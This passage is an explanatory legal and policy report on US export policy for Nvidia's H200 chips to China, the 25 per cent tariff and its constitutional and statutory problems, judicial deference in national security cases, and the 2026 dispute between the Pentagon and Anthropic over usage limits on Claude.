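On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the government taking 25 per cent. By BIS's measure the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. Huang told House investigators a year later that he had countered Trump's initial request for 50 per cent with an offer of 15, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

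Two documents put the decision into effect in January 2026. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is below a set limit. Officials seem to have set the score limit to fit AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

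To qualify, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The rule took effect on publication, without a comment period.

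The relaxed licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring its H200s to the United States first. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States tests a sample from each batch there before Nvidia can ship the chips to China.

The second document, Proclamation 11002, imposes the charge as a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips when they arrive in America (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). On a chip with a declared value of $20,000, Nvidia owes $5,000. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, government use and any other use that the commerce secretary thinks will strengthen the domestic supply chain.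 The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out, as earlier steel tariffs did.

The president's announcement connected the 25 per cent to China, but the BIS rule does not mention the 25 per cent, and the body of the proclamation does not mention China.

### Sales up to December 2026

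Nvidia sold almost no H200s to China at first. China had received none by April 2026, according to Feith. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing caused much of the delay by initially blocking imports. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under China's own case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

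Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in one quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them and had left China out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The tariff on that quarter's chips would have been $600 million if their declared value equalled their sale price.

The licences cover nearly 580,000 H200s, according to a House filing cited in BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). By BIS's measure, that is more than eleven times the basic three-year allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave countries such as India and Switzerland. It is also close to the middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, sales in the autumn quarter would come to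 just under 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the licensed total.

Case-by-case review protects security only if officials feel free to refuse a licence. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### The constitutional ban on export taxes

Article I of the Constitution forbids Congress to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court's test for charges on exporters comes from *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), in which the Court unanimously struck down, for exports, a harbour maintenance charge that Congress had set at 0.125 per cent of the value of cargo. The Court held that the government may collect a user fee from exporters, meaning a "charge designed as compensation for Government-supplied services, facilities,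 or benefits", but that the fee must fairly match the exporter's use of the service. The harbour charge did not meet this test because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a port.

The chip tariff would probably fail the same test. Huang called the 25 per cent charge a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", according to BigGo Finance, but private laboratories inspect the chips, and testing an expensive chip need not cost more than testing a cheap one. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that the administration does not appear to have defended the charge as a user fee.

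The government could more plausibly argue that the charge is not an export tax. Nvidia owes it when chips enter the country, some chips for domestic use might also be liable, and a chip made in America and sold to China would escape it. But the Court has long considered how a tax works, not just what it is called. In 1915 it struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance as applied to exports, because insurance was an integral part of exporting. H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires it, so a court could easily see the tariff as a charge on goods already being exported. Because so many domestic uses are exempt, the opponents have the stronger argument.

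The August 2025 deal may have been safer on this point because H20s could travel directly from Taiwan to China, and the Constitution bans taxes on goods exported "from any State". Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban covers goods shipped from abroad. The administration brought the H200s to America so that it could tax them as imports, but this also made their onward shipment an export from the United States.

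### The ban on licence fees

ECRA also bars the government, at 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), from charging a fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The 15 per cent share was hard to reconcile with this ban, since the president had said he wanted payment in return for his approval.

The tariff partly separates the payment from the licence. Customs officers collect it under a separate statute, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, and a company owes it whether or not BIS grants a licence. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless thinks the phrase "in connection with" arguably covers a fee charged under another law, though it found no court decision interpreting the phrase. Dong argues that the government has only moved the payment from licensing to customs.

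The charge also needs a valid basis in section 232, without which it would be a tax that Congress never authorised. Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court upheld import licence fees under it in 1976, and mentioned the section's power over duties again in February 2026 when it struck down tariffs under IEEPA. The security finding behind the chip tariff was that America depends too heavily on foreign factories and fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. A tariff that exempts most chips for American use does little to reduce that dependence, although its defenders can say that it encourages companies to make chips in the United States for export.

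### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the government's action caused and that a judge can remedy. Nvidia and AMD could show this because they bear the charge, but they have little reason to sue. If they won, the government could refuse the licences, and they would lose all the revenue from the sales instead of a quarter of it. The Cato Institute, which considers the 15 per cent deal probably unconstitutional, doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

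Despite ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review, courts can hear constitutional challenges. Dong argues that they can also step in when an agency breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition, such as the one on licence fees.

Dong thinks many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers facing longer waits for chips. Their harm comes from the licences rather than the payments, so they would need to persuade a judge that the government would not have granted the licences without the money. Trump's remarks would help, but many of these companies may be reluctant to sue because they need Nvidia's goodwill or export licences of their own.

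States may be better placed to challenge the payments in court. A federal charge on Nvidia's sales would directly reduce the tax revenue of California and other states by lowering the profits they tax. States also do not need chip export licences. But a state would have to prove its loss under its own tax formula, and the loss would be small while sales remain low.

In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement. They cited the ban on licence fees but asked only for access to company records.

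### Arguments over selling the chips

President Trump justified the H200 decision by citing American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so continued sales could keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier and deprive Huawei of customers. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the 15 per cent deal a "beta test" that could spread to other industries (Fortune, 2025).

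The payments are small, since even $600 million a quarter would cover less than an hour of federal spending. The argument that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology is more serious, but such dependence requires China's cooperation, and Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that officials there saw it as a danger. Feith adds that Chinese companies could use American chips to build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.

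Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said that the 15 per cent deal made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee". A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and the government has little basis for requiring a licence if the chip would not help that military. Bessent argued that the H20 raised no security concern, though the government had restricted it only four months earlier.

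The administration can answer that security risk is a matter of degree, and that licensing officials often accept a small risk under conditions. The January rule contains such conditions, including the cap on volume and the ban on military users, but they would make sense without any payment, and there is no security reason for the 25 per cent charge. The charge also makes it harder for Washington to ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines on security grounds while it takes a share of Nvidia's chip sales.

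### Bills in Congress

The most direct response is H.R. 6875, the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would generally forbid licences for certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. Feith, who supports the legislation, instead describes a requirement that the Commerce Department notify Congress and certify sensitive licences before approving them. Congress could block a sale by doing nothing under the first description, but would have to act to block one under Feith's.

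Other bills address related gaps. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include technical measures for detecting smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export law to renting computing power. BIS's November rule partly addresses the same gap by restricting the chips that go into data centres, but only a statute could settle whether the agency may regulate the rental itself. In June the Senate Banking Committee was still considering whether to take up this package.

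The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China, but Congress dropped the provision from the final act in December 2025. A month later, BIS added a similar condition to its H200 rule, and it can remove that condition without a vote in Congress.

House committees have also investigated, questioning Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026 and releasing the transcript three days later. Huang told them that Nvidia would comply with a revenue share if the government enacted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

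## How far courts had deferred to national security claims by February 2026

A company that sues over a blocked sale, an export ban or a charge on chips can expect the government to ask the judge for deference on national security. Lawyers use "deference" to mean three things. Congress may have barred courts from reviewing all or part of a dispute. A judge who hears the case may accept the government's view of the facts, including its predictions about what a foreign power will do. The judge may also accept the government's reading of the statute. By February 2026, the government could rely on Congress's limits on review and could usually expect courts to accept its predictions, but it had lost several important arguments about what the statutes meant.

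### Laws that keep judges out

ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so a judge cannot strike one down merely for being arbitrary or poorly supported. The CFIUS statute bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. It sends most other challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

IEEPA has no such bar, but the APA applies only to agencies. The president is not an agency, so a company has to sue the department that carries out the order. Judges have also been very reluctant to question whether an emergency exists, and in the 2026 tariff case the government argued that they had no power to do so.

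| Law | What judges will not review | What a company can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Whether BIS had good reasons or enough evidence | A breach of the Constitution, or of a specific and clear prohibition in the act |
| CFIUS statute | The president's decision to block a deal, and the findings behind it | A breach of the Constitution, including an unfair procedure |
| IEEPA | In practice, whether there is an emergency | A breach of the Constitution; that the act does not allow the measure; that the department's reasons were poor |

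Courts still hear constitutional claims unless there is very clear evidence that Congress meant to exclude them. A company can also argue that an official acted wholly outside the statute, or "ultra vires" (Latin for "beyond the powers"). That argument rarely works, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows.

Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government says the authorities imprison Uyghurs and force them to work. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denies. ECRA requires the department to list foreign parties under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and threats to critical infrastructure. Changji argued that the department could not use the list against human rights abusers because human rights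 appear in a different paragraph of the act.

The court disagreed, comparing Changji's claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It held that a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. ECRA does not forbid the department to list companies over human rights, and another clause allows any further action needed to carry out the act, as long as no law prohibits it. The judges also gave the department extra deference because the statute concerned security and foreign policy.

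Changji had also objected to the evidence. The department's regulation calls for "specific and articulable facts" before the department lists a company. The D.C. Circuit doubted that breaking a regulation could ever count as acting ultra vires (beyond legal authority), and held that, either way, it could not examine the department's factual findings in this kind of case. The appeal therefore ended without a ruling on whether the mill used forced labour.

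The same test applies to American companies. Eleven days earlier, the D.C. Circuit (2022) had ruled against FedEx, which challenged the department's policy of penalising carriers that unknowingly help with an illegal export.

This reasoning supports most AI export controls. ECRA does not mention model weights, but under *Changji Esquel* a company would need to find a provision that forbids BIS from controlling them. The chip payments are more vulnerable to legal challenge because ECRA bans licence fees.

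### The right to answer the evidence

The wind-farm company Ralls won its case on procedural grounds. Its owners were two Chinese citizens who held senior posts at a Chinese manufacturer. In 2012, without first notifying CFIUS, Ralls bought four small companies that were developing wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them.

In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the CFIUS statute did not prevent Ralls from claiming an unfair procedure, but later dismissed that claim. The judge found that Ralls had lost no property that the Constitution protects and had received a fair enough hearing in any case. The D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2014. It held that Ralls fully owned the companies under state law and had not given up its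 rights by skipping the voluntary CFIUS filing. Before the president took Ralls's property, the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

The right is valuable but narrow. It does not cover classified evidence, which may be the most important part, and the president can still make the same decision after hearing the company's answer. The parties settled in 2015, and no court considered whether the wind farms were dangerous. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that most companies notify CFIUS before closing a deal. At that stage the buyer does not yet own anything outright, so it may have no property for the Constitution to protect.

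An American AI developer ordered to give up a model it had already trained would be in a stronger position because it would own the model. It would have more difficulty challenging an export ban. The Supreme Court held more than a century ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so losing a foreign market may not count as a loss of property.

### Predictions about danger

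Security cases often depend on predictions of harm. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American business. The government feared that China would force ByteDance to hand over data on 170 million American users. TikTok barely disputed how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it.

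In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. The Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment and found its prediction "at least a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence". Because Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist intelligence agencies, the government did not need to prove that China had already taken the data or was about to. Constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky criticised the ruling in the ABA Journal and noted the Court's "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress".

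In March 2021, however, a court ruled against the Pentagon. Two months earlier, in the last week of President Trump's first term, the Pentagon had listed Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household electronics, as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an IEEPA order, the listing would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese state and on the company's plans to invest in 5G networks and AI.

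Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal trial court in Washington suspended the listing. He noted that hundreds of other Chinese business leaders had received the same award, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He also read the law to require real control by the Chinese state or military, which the Pentagon had not shown. The matter did not look urgent either, because the Pentagon had left the listing power unused for about twenty years after Congress created it in 1998. The government dropped the listing in May 2021.

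The two courts used much the same test, because the APA also requires "substantial evidence" in such cases. The outcomes differed mostly because of the evidence. Congress acted against TikTok after years of investigation and failed negotiations over safeguards, while the Pentagon had a short memorandum about Xiaomi. The Xiaomi ruling also gives a reason not to treat work on AI as proof of military ties, since almost any large technology company would meet that standard. But Xiaomi could challenge the evidence only because Congress had not exempted the Pentagon's list from the APA. *Changji Esquel* suggests that Xiaomi would have lost if BIS had put it on the Entity List based on the same memorandum.

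The Supreme Court treated the TikTok case as unusual. It had only weeks to decide, called for caution with new technologies, and described its analysis as narrow. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Its deference to a law that both parties had supported in Congress does not automatically extend to a decision by one official.

### Arguments over what a statute allows

President Trump had already tried to ban TikTok in August 2020, under IEEPA. The act does not let the president restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as films, photographs and news reports. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Another exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

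The government argued that it was regulating business deals with ByteDance, such as hosting and app-store services, and that any effect on videos was incidental. Two federal judges, in Washington and Pennsylvania, rejected this argument because IEEPA bars the government from regulating such exchanges even "indirectly". People use TikTok to exchange videos, so a ban on the services that keep it running would stop the exchange. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the courts blocked the restrictions before they took effect because the restrictions exceeded the government's authority under IEEPA. The Washington judge accepted that China posed a serious threat, but that did not change what the act allowed.

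A parallel order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payments app, failed on other grounds. American users sued, and in September 2020 a judge in San Francisco suspended the ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for the app. The government had plenty of evidence about China in general, but little evidence that it needed a complete ban on WeChat rather than narrower steps such as keeping the app off official phones.

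TikTok won in court against a president who relied on a 1977 statute, then lost its challenge to a new act of Congress aimed at much the same danger. The government made largely the same security argument both times, but the second time it had clear legal authority.

#### Loper Bright and its limits

After *Chevron* in 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing rules. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they may still learn from the agency's experience.

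Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that export controls are at risk because judges who no longer defer to agencies might read broad terms such as "national security" more narrowly. BIS justifies many additions to the Entity List with such terms, and Moloney finds that the list has expanded without clear justification.

The risk to BIS is probably smaller than this suggests. *Loper Bright* rests on a section of the APA that tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. The test in *Changji Esquel* was already harder on companies than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* does not necessarily help them. In 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court repeated the "Hail Mary" comparison in a case about nuclear waste.

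Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency stays within its limits. Congress does this routinely in security statutes. For example, a judge independently interpreting the information power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) might well conclude from the words "in his discretion" that Congress left the choice to the president.

### The 2026 tariff decision

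The Supreme Court considered IEEPA in a much larger case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the government could not name any other law in which "regulate" includes a power to tax. Justice Elena Kagan added that the provision's nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer", combine into 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides regulating importation raises revenue.

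The decision left most of the president's power under IEEPA intact. The majority declined to define everything that "regulate" covers, and described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as typical uses of the act. A ban on dealings with a Chinese AI company would therefore be much closer to those typical uses than a tax on the same dealings.

#### How the justices split on major questions

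Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court used it in 2023 to stop President Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under an emergency law. The tariff case raised the question of whether the doctrine also applies to foreign affairs and national security.

| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Does the doctrine apply? |
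|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, because this is a foreign affairs case; and Congress gave clear authority anyway |

Chief Justice John Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. He also rejected a foreign affairs exception, but only in the case of tariffs. The government had conceded that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime, and he left open what might apply to other powers.

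Justice Neil Gorsuch would relax the major questions doctrine where the Constitution also gives the president some authority, as it does over the armed forces. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sees it as part of reading a law sensibly in context and objects to using it to override the most natural reading.

In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He reasoned that Congress deliberately writes such laws broadly so that presidents can respond to events. He also pointed out that three justices do not accept the doctrine at all and three others would not use it in foreign affairs. With six justices against applying it there, he considered the issue "at least an open question".

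The count is correct, but it helps the government only a little. Three of those six justices ruled against the president using ordinary statutory interpretation of IEEPA. A company challenging an AI order could therefore win without the major questions doctrine if its argument from the statutory text were strong enough.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh largely agreed on what to consider when the doctrine applies: whether the government has newly found the power in an old law, how earlier administrations understood the law, whether the subject fits the official's usual work, and whether the wording is obscure. They disagreed about how these factors applied to tariffs. A rule that used the DPA to license every frontier model would fare badly on these factors, because no president has used the act to license a technology and its text does not mention such a power. The Biden administration's reporting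 rule would have fared better, since it required little of companies and had a precedent in BIS's industry surveys.

It is less clear how a domestic AI order would fare under Kavanaugh's approach, because the government could describe almost any AI rule as part of the competition with China. Gorsuch raised a similar objection to the dissent, asking whether climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic would also count as foreign affairs.

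### Should judges defer less as security claims expand?

In a 2023 essay on "national security creep" in business deals, law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang described how reviews of foreign investment had spread to more kinds of transactions, more countries and, increasingly, American investment abroad. They argued that as governments cite national security for more economic decisions, judges have more reason to question their traditional deference to such claims.

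Part of the argument is about expertise. Judges defer to the Pentagon on missiles because officers know more about missiles than judges do. When officials restrict a dating app or a customer-service chatbot, much of the relevant knowledge is commercial, and courts regularly handle commercial disputes. If the national security label covers most of the economy, a judge can also infer little from it about whether a particular case is dangerous.

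Defenders of deference reply that judges lack both the information and the mandate. Some of the evidence is secret, and a judge sees one case at a time, whereas officials can connect a small purchase to a wider pattern. Voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat, but they cannot remove a judge. Kavanaugh adds that Congress can narrow a law it regrets or refuse to fund its use. Wrongly rejecting a security claim may also do more lasting harm than wrongly accepting one. A developer loses sales if a court wrongly upholds a ban on exporting model weights, but only until someone corrects the error, whereas if the court wrongly lifts the ban, the weights may be copied abroad and nobody can get them back.

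This last argument is a good reason for caution about predictions, but a much weaker reason to accept the government's reading of a statute, because a judge does not need secret intelligence to decide whether "regulate" includes taxation. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle because IEEPA allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. Kavanaugh is confident in Congress but overlooks Gorsuch's point that a president can veto a bill that takes a power back. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to recover a power that a court has read into an old law.

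The Xiaomi case supports a middle position. The judge checked whether the Pentagon's evidence met the test Congress had set, without claiming to know more than the Pentagon about the Chinese military. Courts can do this without running foreign policy. In ECRA, however, Congress told courts not to conduct this kind of review, so in ECRA cases the scholars' criticism of deference is a criticism of the statute.

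### What a lawyer could predict in early 2026

Just after the tariff decision, the same restriction on an AI company could be almost impossible to overturn in court under one statute and legally doubtful under another.

| Possible order | Best argument against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS requires a licence to export chips or closed model weights | BIS broke a specific prohibition in ECRA | Government wins |
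| The president blocks a foreign purchase of an AI developer | The government withheld unclassified evidence | At best, a new hearing |
| An IEEPA order bans a Chinese chatbot | The informational materials exception; users' free speech | Company has a good chance |
| A DPA rule demands confidential safety reports | The reports have too little to do with defence production | Uncertain, leaning towards the government |
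| A DPA rule requires a licence to train any frontier model | Congress never gave that power | Government loses |
| The Pentagon excludes an American AI supplier | Weak evidence, unfair procedure or retaliation for speech | Depends on the record |

The prediction about chatbots follows from the 2020 rulings because a chatbot's answers are text and images that cross a border. It is uncertain because no court had decided whether a machine's output counts as informational material. The outcome for model weights is even harder to predict, because they are a file of information that also works as a tool, and the exception leaves out some material that export law already controls. The government could avoid the issue altogether by using ECRA.

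No appeals court had yet ruled on a security exclusion of a leading American AI developer. The rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon later in 2026 were the first real test of how far courts would defer to the government in such a case.

The timing of a ruling would matter as much as the result. To have an order suspended while its case proceeds, a company must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm no later judgment could repair, and that a suspension is fair to both sides and serves the public interest. Courts weigh security as part of the public interest, so a company with a strong legal argument may still have to obey the order for months. In 2026, a new AI model could become outdated in that time.

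## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, February to September 2026

The dispute began during a contract negotiation, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA). A week later it excluded Anthropic from military work under two supply chain statutes. In August a federal judge in California found the exclusion under one statute illegal, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other.

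### From contract talks to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that the two sides mostly did not dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned the two uses that later caused the dispute. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or enforce the policy by technical means.

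In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

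On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, telling officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

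Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on social media. In the same post, he barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

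On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a security threat. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

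Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It sued in both courts on 9 March.

### What Title I could have compelled

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so neither court had to decide whether it was lawful. The answer depends on what the Pentagon would have demanded.

Title I contains two main powers. The first lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and compel the company to accept them "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Officials use this power by rating orders. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of unrated commercial orders. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a missing part does not hold up the job. The act protects the supplier from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as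 a result.

The second power, allocation, lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, for example by making a cloud company reserve part of a data centre for military use. To control the general civilian market in a material, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

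Earlier access would have been the easiest demand for the Pentagon to justify. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity for all its customers, a rated order could have put the military first. The priority power exists to decide who gets an existing product first, and it should not matter that the product is software. The Pentagon would have had weaker authority to demand a model that Anthropic had not released, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's priority regulations normally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply.

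Hegseth's threat most closely resembles a demand for the same model without the contractual limits. Anthropic would have had to accept different contract terms but not change the model. The government could argue that a power to compel a contract is of little use if the company can set the terms. But the act ties compelled acceptance of a contract to priority over other orders, and Anthropic was not making the Pentagon wait behind other customers. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have pointed out that it had attached usage limits to its military sales from the start.

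That defence has gaps. The regulations let the Commerce Department direct otherwise, and the allocation power allows the president to act "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. A court might also decide that "terms of sale" covers things like price and delivery but not what a customer may do with the product afterwards. The outcome would have been uncertain, though Anthropic's reading of the text is the better one because of the link to priority.

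The Pentagon's authority would have been weakest if it had demanded a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks, a product Anthropic did not sell. The government could have cited President Trump's use of Title I in March 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators, which the carmaker had not previously sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a medical company, and nobody there objected to making them. Title I also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not have ordered individual engineers to stay and do the work. Anthropic would probably also have argued that choosing how a model responds is a form of expression. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument about social media feeds in 2024, but has not decided whether it extends to AI models.

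#### Indispensable supplier or security risk

Hegseth's two threats rested on contradictory premises. Using the DPA would have implied that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel delivery, while the supply chain statutes are meant for products that are too dangerous to keep.

The two ideas can both be true, because a military that relies heavily on one supplier has more to lose if that supplier proves unreliable. The remedies are harder to reconcile, because someone who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to force the company to build another one against its will. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. Both threats make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic in a negotiation, and Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the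 stated fear was not genuine.

### Two supply chain statutes

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, after it became worried in 2010 that globalised production had left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under both, officials must find that there is a supply chain risk, that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

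| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Reach | Sensitive national security systems | An agency's information technology contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
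| Notice | Congressional committees receive the reasons | The supplier can respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where to sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Neither law authorises what Hegseth announced about "any commercial activity". The government's lawyers conceded this in California and did not defend that part of the post.

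### The California judgment

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her judgment covered the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, which she considered together.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Motive was the contested part. The president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

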